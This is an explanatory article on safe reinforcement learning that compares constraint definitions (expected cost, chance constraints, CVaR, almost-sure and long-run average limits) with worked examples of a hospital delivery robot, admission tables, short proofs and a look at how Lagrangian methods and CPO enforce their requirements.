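# Comparing safe reinforcement learning methods that optimize different definitions of safe

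## What safe reinforcement learning methods are asked to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping some kind of harm, such as collisions, overdoses or broken hardware, within a limit. Researchers want such methods for robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment, and more recently for training language models.

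"Within a limit" can mean different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that different papers on safe reinforcement learning solve different problems, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing the safety constraint. Anyone comparing two methods first has to find out which requirement each is designed to meet.

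### One robot, many episodes

A robot that carries parcels along hospital corridors observes its state at every time step (its position, its speed, what its sensors pick up nearby), chooses an action such as a steering command, and arrives in a new state. The new state depends partly on chance, because people walk about and wheels slip. The robot earns reward for making progress and for finishing a delivery. This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The robot, or agent, chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, written π. A policy may be random, so that the robot turns left at a certain junction seven times in ten, for example.

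At each step t, the robot receives a cost c_t, a non-negative number that measures unsafe behaviour and is separate from the reward. Here the cost is 1 if the robot touches an obstacle during that step and 0 otherwise. Each delivery is one episode, and its episode cost is the sum C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T. The designer sets a budget d for the episode cost, say 5 steps of contact per delivery. This specifies the tolerable amount of contact directly. If the designer instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each contact, they would have to guess which penalty leads to a tolerable amount. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a reward to maximize and one or more limits on expected cost.

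A policy produces a distribution of episode costs, because each delivery goes differently. Suppose a policy makes 90 per cent of its deliveries without any contact. In 8 per cent the robot scrapes along a wall for 10 steps, and in 2 per cent it wedges itself against a bed for 60 steps. The mean episode cost is 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 60 = 2, well within a budget of 5, but one delivery in ten exceeds the budget, and the worst reach twelve times the budget. Each definition of safe limits a different feature of this distribution, so whether the policy counts as safe depends on the definition.

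### The definitions and their formulas

In the table, E is the mean over episodes and P is probability. The tail level ε is the fraction of all episodes, taken from the worst, that a definition concerns, so a smaller ε is stricter. The limit b applies to the cost of a step, and the budget d applies to the cost of an episode. The last column applies each definition to the robot above, with d = 5, ε = 0.05 and deliveries that last 200 steps on average.

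| Definition | Requirement | In words | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | The mean episode cost is at most the budget. | 2: met |
| Long-run average cost | lim E[c₁ + … + c_N] / N ≤ b, as N → ∞ | The mean cost per step over an endless run is at most b. | 0.01 per step: depends on b |
| Chance constraint (VaR) | P(C > d) ≤ ε | At most a fraction ε of episodes overruns the budget. | 10 per cent overrun: not met |
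| CVaR | min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / ε } ≤ d | The worst fraction ε of episodes has a mean cost of at most d. | 30: not met |
| Almost-sure, cumulative | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | No episode overruns the budget. | Up to 60: not met |
| Almost-sure, every step | P(c_t ≤ b) = 1 for every t | No single step costs more than b. | Not met for any b below 1 |
| Minimal probability | Maximize reward among policies with P(failure) = p*, where p* is the smallest value any policy can reach | Make failure as unlikely as possible, then seek reward. | Depends on what other policies can do |

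The formulas leave out discounting. Many papers multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that late contact counts for less than early contact. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) discount costs in one of their two problems but not the other. They reason that investors and advertisers care more about present costs, whereas an engineer usually has to take a future threat as seriously as a current one. The undiscounted sum is the natural quantity for a robot in a corridor.

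A chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the budget d. Engineers use that name, while in finance the same idea appears as a limit on value at risk (VaR), the smallest number z for which P(C ≤ z) is at least 1 − ε. Requiring VaR to be at most d is the same as requiring that at most a fraction ε of episodes exceed d. The robot's VaR at ε = 0.05 is 10. If its 60-step jams lasted 600 steps, the VaR would still be 10 and the overrun rate would still be 10 per cent. Chow and colleagues stress this weakness of VaR, which does not reflect how bad the tail is beyond the cut-off.

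Many safety problems have no graded cost, only states that the agent must not enter. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the agent to stay inside a safe set at every step of the episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This is still a chance constraint, in which each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the budget is zero, and δ corresponds to ε.

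Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does account for the size of the overruns. Of the robot's worst 5 per cent of deliveries, two-fifths have a cost of 60 and three-fifths have a cost of 10, so the mean is 30. The expression in the table, from the financial mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev, gives the same number without sorting the episodes. At ν = 0 it is 0 + 2/0.05 = 40, at ν = 10 it is 10 + (0.02 × 50)/0.05 = 30, and at ν = 60 it is 60. The minimum is 30, at ν = 10, which is the VaR. This form suits learning because everything inside it is an ordinary mean, which an algorithm can estimate from sampled episodes while tuning ν as one more parameter alongside the policy.

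*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), like Chow and colleagues, describes CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. This popular definition is correct for continuous distributions but gives the wrong value for the robot's discrete costs. The mean of all deliveries that cost 10 or more is 20, while the CVaR is 30. Counts of contacts or collisions are always discrete, so the minimization form is safer to compute.

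An almost-sure constraint requires every episode to stay within the limit, except in events of probability zero. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative limits in general with an electric car that must not consume more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The example suits almost-sure constraints well, because a car that only kept its mean consumption at the battery's capacity could strand its passengers on many trips.

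The every-step version limits each step instead of the sum. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a robot arm's torque, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. A per-step limit can still allow a large total. If the delivery robot measured how hard it touched things, a gentle rub of 0.1 at each of 200 steps would stay within a per-step limit of 0.2 but add up to 20.

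The minimal-probability objective requires neither a budget nor a tail level, only a definition of failure, such as falling down a staircase. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, illustrate it with an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and the climbers assign death an infinite cost. Every policy therefore has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot distinguish a careful plan from a reckless one. The paper's solution is to minimize the probability of a fatal accident first, then choose the lowest-cost plan among those that achieve the minimum. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) addresses the first step by computing the smallest probability of ever entering an unsafe state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares the CMDP with such priority orderings,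 in which any gain in the first priority, however small, outweighs any gain in the second.

Each of these definitions can apply to the finished policy alone or to every episode of training as well. This choice is separate from the choice of definition, and a method can have strict requirements for the finished policy but none for training, or the reverse.

### Names and symbols that mislead

"Average cost" can mean an average over episodes or an average over time steps. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the first sense when it calls the ordinary bound on E[C] an average constraint. *ACPO* (2023) uses the second, defining average cost as the limit of the mean cost per step as the run length goes to infinity. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) treats a constraint on this per-step average as a different kind from a constraint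 on the discounted sum.

From here on, "expected cost" means the mean over episodes and "long-run average cost" means the mean per step. Two robots can have the same long-run average cost but different expected costs. The delivery robot averages 2 contacts in a 200-step delivery. A slower robot that averages 4 contacts in 400 steps has the same long-run average cost, 0.01 per step, but makes twice as much contact per parcel. Adding idle time at the charging dock would lower the long-run average cost without preventing any collisions. Long-run average cost may well be the right measure for a machine that runs without natural episodes, such as a cooling system.

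The word "cost" also means different things in different papers. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) requires the average cost to exceed a threshold, so a high cost is desirable. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) use average cost to measure how well the agent performs its task rather than how safe it is. They define safety as staying inside a safe set. Over an endless run, the chance of never leaving that set usually shrinks towards zero, so they rate a policy by how slowly it shrinks. They also object to expected cumulative cost in general, because it spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory even though a car can crash in a single time step.

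The symbol α is the most confusing. Chow and colleagues use it as a confidence level in their CVaR problem, so their α = 0.95 corresponds to ε = 0.05. In their chance-constrained problem, α is the cost limit and β is the permitted probability. They also describe CVaR in one sentence as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, but the formula next to it uses a fraction of 1 − α. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses α as a confidence level.

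Sootla and colleagues adopt the formula with 1 − α, then run a CVaR baseline at α = 0.01 and present it as an approximation of almost-sure safety. That description fits only if α is the fraction of episodes in the tail, here the worst 1 per cent. Under their own formula, α = 0.01 would give the mean of the worst 99 per cent of episodes, which is nearly the plain mean.

Chow and colleagues count an episode as a violation when its cost equals or exceeds the limit, whereas the chance constraint in the table counts only costs above it. This small difference has no effect when costs are continuous. When costs are whole numbers, a policy whose cost always equals the limit has no violations under the table's constraint but one in every episode under Chow and colleagues' definition.

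### Where the definitions came from

The expected-cost form is the oldest in wide use. Its standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which built on work from the 1980s. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, Altman established that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though this policy may have to randomize. Randomizing lets the agent mix bolder and more careful behavior in the proportion that makes its expected cost equal the budget.

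The minimal-probability objective developed separately, in research on automated planning. Teichteil-Königsbuch's *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* proposed a rule similar to that of Kolobov and colleagues in the same year: among the policies that maximize the probability of reaching the goal, choose one with the lowest cost. The standard theory then assumed that some policy reaches the goal with certainty, and both rules were meant to remove that assumption.

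Chow and colleagues did the most to bring CVaR and chance constraints into reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had usually put risk into the objective, for example by penalizing variance, and Chow and colleagues found only a few who had treated it as a constraint. Chow's group took CVaR from portfolio optimization and tested their algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements.

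Almost-sure budgets followed several years later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues gave the agent a damage budget that no trajectory may exceed, and let the agent observe how much was left. Sootla and colleagues built the same idea into a wrapper around the training environment that works with many existing learning algorithms. Adding the remaining budget, or the cost so far, to what the policy observes is called state augmentation. Chow and colleagues had already used a version of it for CVaR.

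Researchers still confuse these lines of work. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) lists state augmentation among the techniques that bound expected cumulative cost, citing Sootla and colleagues. But Sootla and colleagues proposed their formulation as a stronger alternative to that bound.

### Why expected cost became the default

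Expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. Both are means of a sum over time steps. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for its popularity, and the consequence takes one line to write down. For any weight λ, and with the same discount factor for reward and cost,

E[Σ (r_t − λc_t)] = E[Σ r_t] − λ E[Σ c_t].

The left side is the expected total of a new reward, r − λc, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize with no new theory and hardly any new code. A Lagrangian method finds the right λ during training. It raises λ when the mean cost is above the budget and lowers λ (though never below zero) when the mean cost is below the budget, in steps proportional to the gap. With a step factor of 0.1, a robot that averages 8 contacts against a budget of 5 would see λ go up by 0.3. The final λ can be read as the amount of reward needed to offset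 one more unit of cost.

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), let x(s,a) be the frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Expected reward is the sum of x(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, and expected cost is the sum of x(s,a) c(s,a). Both are linear in x, so a small CMDP with known transition probabilities can be written as a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Well-known algorithms such as Constrained Policy Optimization and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization also start from the expected-cost form.

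The probability of an overrun does not split up in this way, because the damage a contact does depends on how many came before it. With a budget of 5, the fifth contact of a delivery is harmless and the sixth breaks the constraint, so no fixed penalty per contact can capture this. Castellano and colleagues prove that, for almost-sure constraints, a policy that depends only on the current state is in general not good enough, and the agent has to keep track of how much of the budget it has used. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* describes it as unsurprising that the designers of the leading constrained algorithms chose cumulative constraints, because those algorithms work by computing gradients of the objective and the constraint.

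These are reasons of convenience, and they do not show that a user cares about the mean. Sometimes a user does. If contact only scuffs the paint, the hospital pays for the total over the year, and several good deliveries offset a bad one. But a limit on the mean also lets the agent be less safe in some situations if it is safer in others. Sootla and colleagues saw this in a simulated double pendulum, where two expected-cost methods learned policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The constraint held on average, but costs varied widely between episodes.

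### Two policies with the same numbers

In a toy problem by Castellano and colleagues, an agent can go left or right. Going left brings 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of damage, and the agent then chooses again. Going right ends the episode. Under an almost-sure damage budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode yields a reward of 5 and damage of 5.

Under an expected-cost limit of 5, Castellano and colleagues consider the best policy that ignores the past, which goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its mean reward and mean damage are both 5. One episode in six ends immediately with no reward or damage. An episode exceeds 5 units of damage if the agent goes left six times in a row, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33 per cent.

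Research papers commonly compare methods in a table with one column for mean reward and one for mean cost. These two policies would have identical rows in such a table, 5 and 5, although one never exceeds the budget and the other exceeds it in a third of its episodes. When two methods pursue different requirements, the table may not show whether each method meets its own.

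## Which policies each definition of safe admits

A definition of safe determines which policies a safe reinforcement learning method can choose from, and the method searches among them for the one with the highest reward.

### Five policies under one budget

Suppose a designer must choose one of five fixed policies to use in every episode, with a budget d of 10 and a tail level ε of 5 per cent.

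| Policy | Episode cost | Reward | Mean cost | Probability of overrun | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 9 | 6 | 9 | 0% | 9 |
| E | 8 (99%) or 15 (1%) | 8 | 8.07 | 1% | 9.4 |
| B | 0 (95%) or 60 (5%) | 10 | 3 | 5% | 60 |
| G | 12 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 11 | 9.6 | 80% | 12 |
| F | 0 (95%) or 400 (5%) | 12 | 20 | 5% | 400 |

E's CVaR is the mean cost of its worst 5 per cent of episodes. These are the 1 per cent with a cost of 15 and another 4 per cent with a cost of 8, so the CVaR is (0.01 × 15 + 0.04 × 8) / 0.05 = 9.4.

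| Definition | Admitted policies | Highest reward among them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | A, E, B, G | G, with 11 |
| Chance constraint | A, E, B, F | F, with 12 |
| CVaR | A, E | E, with 8 |
| Almost-sure | A | A, with 6 |

Each definition leads to a different policy. Under the expected-cost constraint, the designer chooses G, which exceeds the budget in four episodes out of five, though never by more than 2. Under the chance constraint, the designer chooses F, whose cost is forty times the budget in one episode out of twenty. Policy B satisfies both constraints, yet its CVaR is six times the budget, so imposing both together is still weaker than imposing a CVaR constraint.

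Without policy A, no remaining policy is almost-surely safe, so the almost-sure problem has no solution. The minimal-probability objective still has one. If failure means exceeding the budget, the solution is E, which has the lowest remaining failure probability at 1 per cent. Whether this objective admits a policy depends on which other policies are available. A new policy that failed in 0.5 per cent of episodes would replace E, however little reward it earned.

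The ban on randomizing also affects which policies are admitted. In a small example in *ProSh* (2025), the best policy under an expected-cost limit of 0.5 takes each of two actions half the time. Similarly, if a designer could choose between F and G at random before each episode, an expected-cost constraint would admit using F in one episode out of 26 on average and G in the rest. The mean cost would be (25 × 9.6 + 20) / 26 = 10, exactly the budget, and the mean reward would rise from 11 to about 11.04.

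CVaR, by contrast, can be higher for a mixture of two policies than for either policy alone. If the designer tosses a fair coin to choose between A and E, 0.5 per cent of episodes cost 15, half cost 9 and the rest cost 8. The CVaR is then (0.005 × 15 + 0.045 × 9) / 0.05 = 9.6. A budget of 9.5 would therefore admit A and E individually but not the coin toss between them.

### Which definitions imply which

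Three short proofs establish that the pattern in the table holds for every policy, provided the definitions use the same cost, budget and tail level.

Any policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint with the same limit d. CVaR is the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / ε. If the cost C never exceeds d, setting ν = d makes the second term zero and the expression equal to d, so CVaR is at most d.

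Any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. If a policy breaks the chance constraint, more than a fraction ε of its episodes have a cost above d. Every episode in the worst fraction ε then has a cost above d, so their mean cost is also above d and the policy breaks the CVaR constraint too.

**CVaR implies expected cost.** Since ε is at most 1, dividing by it cannot make a non-negative number smaller. For every ν,

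ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / ε ≥ ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] ≥ ν + E[C − ν] = E[C].

The minimum over ν is therefore at least E[C], so a policy with a CVaR of at most d also has a mean of at most d.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Policy E satisfies the CVaR constraint but exceeds the budget in 1 per cent of episodes. Policy B satisfies the expected-cost and chance constraints but not the CVaR constraint. The expected-cost and chance constraints do not imply each other either, because policy G satisfies only the former and policy F only the latter.

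The second proof has a counterpart in finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that CVaR is never below VaR, and is strictly above it whenever a loss worse than the VaR is possible. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this to treat CVaR as a "safe approximation" of a chance constraint, meaning that any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. Their own method uses a condition on the mean and variance of the cost that admits even fewer policies.

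Trained policies can also meet a cost budget on average but exceed it in the tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, using 100 episodes per trained policy. On the PointGoal1 task, Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19 across three training runs, but its mean cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 139. None of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task kept this tail mean within the budget. The other eight also failed the weaker requirement of staying within the budget on average, so only Constrained Policy Optimization on PointGoal1 shows a gap between the two definitions.

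Sootla and colleagues compared almost-sure and CVaR constraints in practice. Their CVaR baseline could still leave a significant number of episodes over the budget, which a CVaR constraint allows, as policy E shows. But their CVaR method failed outright on the simulated robot arm task, so some of the overruns may come from poor training.

The ordering no longer holds when budgets differ. An expected-cost limit of 2 rejects all five policies in the example, while the CVaR constraint with a budget of 10 admits two of them. A claim that a method uses a stricter definition is therefore of little use without both budgets. Researchers also choose budgets to convert one kind of constraint into another. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a suitably chosen limit on cumulative cost implies a chance constraint but is not equivalent to it.

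### From the mean to the worst case

CVaR, also called expected shortfall, covers the whole range between expected cost and the almost-sure constraint. At ε = 1, the worst fraction is all the episodes, so CVaR is the mean cost. As ε shrinks towards zero, CVaR rises towards the highest cost that can occur. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR changes continuously with ε and never falls as ε shrinks.

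In the example, the designer can keep the budget at 10 and vary only the tail level ε. E's CVaR is 8 + 0.07/ε for ε of at least 1 per cent, B's is 3/ε for ε of at least 5 per cent, and G's is 9.6/ε for ε of at least 80 per cent. F's CVaR is never below 20, so no tail level admits it.

| Tail level ε | Policies that the CVaR constraint admits | Highest reward among them |
|---|---|---|
| 96% to 100% | A, E, B, G | G, with 11 |
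| 30% to just under 96% | A, E, B | B, with 10 |
| 3.5% to just under 30% | A, E | E, with 8 |
| Below 3.5% | A | A, with 6 |

At one end of the range of ε, a CVaR constraint gives the designer the same policy as an expected-cost constraint, and at the other end the same policy as the almost-sure constraint. Without a stated ε, a CVaR constraint could be almost any requirement in that range.

The chance constraint reacts more abruptly to changes in ε. At ε = 5 per cent it admits F, whose VaR is 0. At 4.9 per cent the VaR of F is 400, and the best admissible policy is E. Lowering ε by a tenth of a percentage point therefore cuts the reward by a third, while E's CVaR rises only from 9.4 to 9.43. Rockafellar and Uryasev regard such jumps in VaR as a serious fault in a measure that banks rely on. As the table shows, a CVaR constraint can also switch abruptly from one policy to another, but it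 does so because a smoothly changing CVaR crosses the budget.

A CVaR constraint with a small ε can admit policies that an almost-sure constraint rules out. For example, a policy might incur a cost of 1,000 in one episode in a million and zero in the rest. At ε = 1 per cent its CVaR is 0.1, so a budget of 10 admits it. When an episode can have only finitely many costs, CVaR equals the largest of them once ε is no greater than that cost's probability. That means an ε of at most 1 per cent for E and at most one in a million for the policy above. A designer therefore has to know how rare the worst event is to know which ε is small enough.

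The formula used for CVaR can also change which policy is chosen. The popular definition, the mean of all costs at or above the VaR, gives 8.07 for policy E and 3 for policy B, so a designer who used it would admit B and choose it for its reward of 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev also define an "upper" version, the mean of all costs strictly above the VaR, which is 15 for E. A designer who used this version would reject E and choose A instead.

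### When the definitions coincide

If a policy has the same cost in every episode, as A does, its mean, VaR, CVaR and worst-case cost are all equal. The expected-cost, chance, CVaR and almost-sure constraints therefore either all admit it or all reject it. The definitions can differ only on policies whose cost varies between episodes.

When the budget is zero, the expected-cost, CVaR and almost-sure constraints admit the same policies. Cost is never negative, so its mean is zero only if the cost is zero with probability one. An almost-sure limit of zero on each step also admits the same policies, since a sum of non-negative costs is zero only if every term is. The chance constraint remains weaker. With d = 0 and ε = 5 per cent, it admits B and F, which have no cost in 95 per cent of episodes, while the other definitions reject all five policies.

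This equivalence holds only when the budget is exactly zero. With an expected-cost budget of 0.01, a policy could incur a cost of 400 in one episode out of every 40,000 and zero in the rest. Training a policy to a small mean cost therefore does not approximate almost-sure safety in any sense that limits the cost of the worst episode.

Another special case is a failure signal that can occur at most once per episode, such as a cost of 1 when the robot falls down the stairs and the episode ends. The episode cost is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the mean cost is p. An expected-cost limit of 0.01 is the same as requiring that at most 1 per cent of episodes end in a fall. For problems of this kind, an ordinary expected-cost method already limits the probability of failure.

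With a discount factor γ, the expected cost no longer equals the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that it becomes a weighted average of the failure probabilities over all possible horizons, with less weight on longer ones. This average equals the probability of failing before a random deadline that has a chance 1 − γ of arriving at each step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fall after 300 steps has an expected discounted cost of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so it would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.05 even though its failure probability is 100 per cent.

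A CVaR constraint on a one-time failure signal also limits the failure probability, but more tightly. The CVaR is p/ε if the failure probability p is below ε, and 1 otherwise. With ε = 5 per cent and a CVaR limit of 0.2, the failure probability is at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, makes the same point about yes-or-no failure signals in general.

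A designer can turn any chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint by changing the cost. Tangri and Calliess give each episode a new cost of 1 if its original cost exceeds the budget and 0 if not. The mean of the new cost is the probability of exceeding the original budget, and ε becomes the new budget. The two definitions in the example are therefore independent only if they use the same cost signal. The new signal is harder to learn from, because an agent that rarely exceeds the original budget rarely sees a nonzero cost.

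The minimal-probability objective and the almost-sure constraint admit the same policies whenever some policy is almost-surely safe, because the smallest possible failure probability is then zero and only the almost-surely safe policies reach it. If A is available, for example, both select A. When no policy is almost-surely safe, the two differ because the almost-sure problem has no solution.

### What a long-run average leaves out

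A limit on the long-run average cost has no fixed place in this ordering, because a finite number of accidents doesn't affect that average. If a robot's accidents add up to a total cost of K and then stop, the average over N steps is K/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. A robot that crashes a thousand times in its first month and never again therefore has the same long-run average cost as one that never crashes.

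In *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, Jonsson (2017) says the standard criticism of average criteria is that they ignore early rewards. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of c, then receives rewards that alternate between 0 and 2 forever. The long-run average is 1 either way, so taking the 2 counts as optimal even if c is enormous. If the numbers were costs, an enormous accident at the start would likewise not affect whether a policy met a limit on average cost.

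*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the same limitation in terms of transient states, which an agent eventually leaves for good. What happens in these states does not affect the long-run average. In safety problems, they often include the states a robot passes through before it settles into its routine and those leading up to a crash that ends its operation.

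A limit on long-run average cost does not rule out one-time failures. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 when it is destroyed and no cost afterwards. Every policy then has a long-run average cost of zero, including one that destroys the robot by driving it down the stairs. Even an average-cost limit of zero admits that policy, whereas an expected-cost budget of zero would reject it.

Accidents that keep recurring do count toward a long-run average. If a robot crashes once every 1,000 steps and a technician repairs it each time, its average stays at 0.001 crashes per step for as long as it runs. Limiting the long-run average makes sense for little in safety besides repairable harm like this.

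### A published map of the definitions

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* relates many of these definitions formally. Wachi and colleagues number their seven formulations as follows.

| No. | Formulation | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected cumulative | The mean episode cost |
| 2 | State constraint | The mean number of visits to unsafe states |
| 3 | Joint chance constraint | The probability of ever visiting an unsafe state |
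| 4 | Expected per-step, varying limit | The mean cost at each step, with its own limit for each step |
| 5 | Almost-sure cumulative | The cost of every episode |
| 6 | Almost-sure per-step, constant limit | The cost of every step, with the same limit throughout |
| 7 | Almost-sure per-step, varying limit | The cost of every step, with its own limit for each step |

Safety formulations can be compared by the sets of policies they admit. One formulation has "transformability" into another if, for each constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind admits exactly the same policies. A formulation is a "conservative approximation" of another if, for each constraint of the other kind, it has a constraint that admits only policies the other constraint admits, though perhaps not all of them. An algorithm for a conservative approximation therefore finds policies that are safe under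 the other formulation, but may miss the best one.

Their three theorems show that formulations 4 and 7 are the most general. Formulations 1 and 2 can be transformed into 4, and formulations 5 and 6 into 7. Formulation 4 is a conservative approximation of 3 because the probability of at least one unsafe visit is never more than the mean number of such visits. The mean can be much larger than the probability. For example, a robot that enters an unsafe area in 1 per cent of episodes and stays there for 20 steps has a mean of 0.2 unsafe visits per episode, since each step counts as a visit. A limit of 0.05 on the probability would admit this robot, but the same limit on the mean would reject it.

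Tracking the remaining budget converts a cumulative budget into per-step limits. An episode stays within its total budget exactly when each step's cost is no more than the budget remaining before it. Wachi and colleagues therefore set each step's limit to the remaining budget in the almost-sure case, and to the mean remaining budget under the policy in the expected case.

The reduction holds only if these per-step limits may change with the policy or with what has happened so far, although the survey defines formulations 4 and 7 with a given threshold for each step. For example, when episodes have two steps and costs are certain, a total budget of 1 admits a policy that costs 1 and then 0 and a policy that costs 0 and then 1, but rejects a policy that costs 1 at both steps. Fixed limits that admit the first two policies must allow a cost of 1 at each step, so they also admit the third and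 cannot reproduce the total budget.

This causes little trouble in the almost-sure case, because the agent can track its current limit by subtracting its costs as it goes, which amounts to state augmentation. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the reduction and explicitly assumes that the agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step. In the expected case, the limit at each step is the mean remaining budget over all episodes of the policy under evaluation. A designer must estimate the policy's expected costs to know that limit, which is the original problem. The survey recommends research on formulations 4 and 7 because per-step constraints are easier to handle than cumulative ones, but formulation 4 largely loses this advantage when its limits come from a cumulative budget.

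CVaR is not among the seven formulations, and neither of the two general ones can replace it. Whether a policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint with limits that depend only on past costs depends on which costs can occur, regardless of their probabilities. Such a constraint cannot distinguish policy E, which has a cost of 15 in 1 per cent of episodes, from a policy that has the same possible costs, 8 and 15, in the same circumstances but reaches 15 in 10 per cent of episodes. E's CVaR is 9.4, which is within the budget, while the other policy's is 15, which exceeds it. If two policies satisfy an expected per-step constraint with fixed limits, so does a coin toss between them, because its expected cost at each step is the average of theirs. But the coin toss between A and E has a higher CVaR than either policy, so a CVaR constraint can admit both policies and reject the mixture.

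## Checking what a method actually enforces

The safety requirement in a paper is usually a formula, but training shapes the policy using whatever number the algorithm compares with a limit, and that number can differ from the formula. Readers can find it in the algorithm or its code. What the method enforces also depends on what the cost function measures, whether the summed cost is discounted, which starting states it is averaged over, what the policy observes, which approximations the method uses, and whether the requirement covers training or only the final policy.

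### Two methods for expected cost

A Lagrangian method repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update two critics, which are learned functions that predict future reward and future cost from a state and an action.
3. Adjust the policy to increase predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J − d)), where J is the mean episode cost in the batch and η is a step size.

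The last step applies the requirement, and only to the mean cost. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, two policies with the same mean cost produce the same change in λ, however different their worst episodes are. λ also lags behind the policy, so the mean can swing above and below the budget for much of training. The method therefore pushes the mean cost of recent training episodes towards the budget, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets it. Some versions update λ from the cost critic's prediction instead of recorded costs, so errors in that prediction change the requirement the method actually enforces.

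Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) builds the limit into each update of the policy. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, and let g and b be the gradients of mean reward and mean cost with respect to those parameters. CPO solves

maximize g·x subject to J + b·x ≤ d and D(x) ≤ δ,

where D(x) measures how much the policy's action probabilities change. The second condition keeps the update small, because the straight-line predictions g·x and b·x are accurate only near the current policy. If the mean cost is 4 and the budget is 5, the update may add at most 1 to the predicted cost. When no small update can meet the budget, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost.

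Achiam and colleagues, who introduced CPO in 2017, prove that if an update solves its constrained problem exactly, the new policy's expected discounted cost exceeds the limit by at most √(2δ) γm / (1 − γ)². Here m is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from using the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the default settings of Sootla and colleagues, the bound is about 1,400m, so even m = 0.01 would allow an excess of 14. CPO also replaces the exact problem with the linear one above. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) suspect that such approximation errors cause CPO to exceed its limit on harder navigation tasks.

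### The cost signal, discounting and starting states

Benchmarks define cost in different ways. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, a step has a cost of 1 when the robot moves faster than a threshold. In Sootla and colleagues' pendulum task, the cost is 1 when the pole leans 25 degrees from upright and falls linearly to 0 at −25 and 75 degrees. Under a budget of 30, the pole can stay at 25 degrees for 30 steps or at 50 degrees for 60 steps. "Safe with probability one" then means that no episode's total cost exceeds 30, though the pole may still enter the unsafe range in every episode.

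Discounting can change the requirement even when the cost signal is the right one. Yang and colleagues train with discounted costs and convert the budget to match. They assume that every step costs the same, which gives a limit of

d (1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ) T)

for episodes of T steps. With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2.5. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar conversion, assuming that a violation is equally likely at every step.

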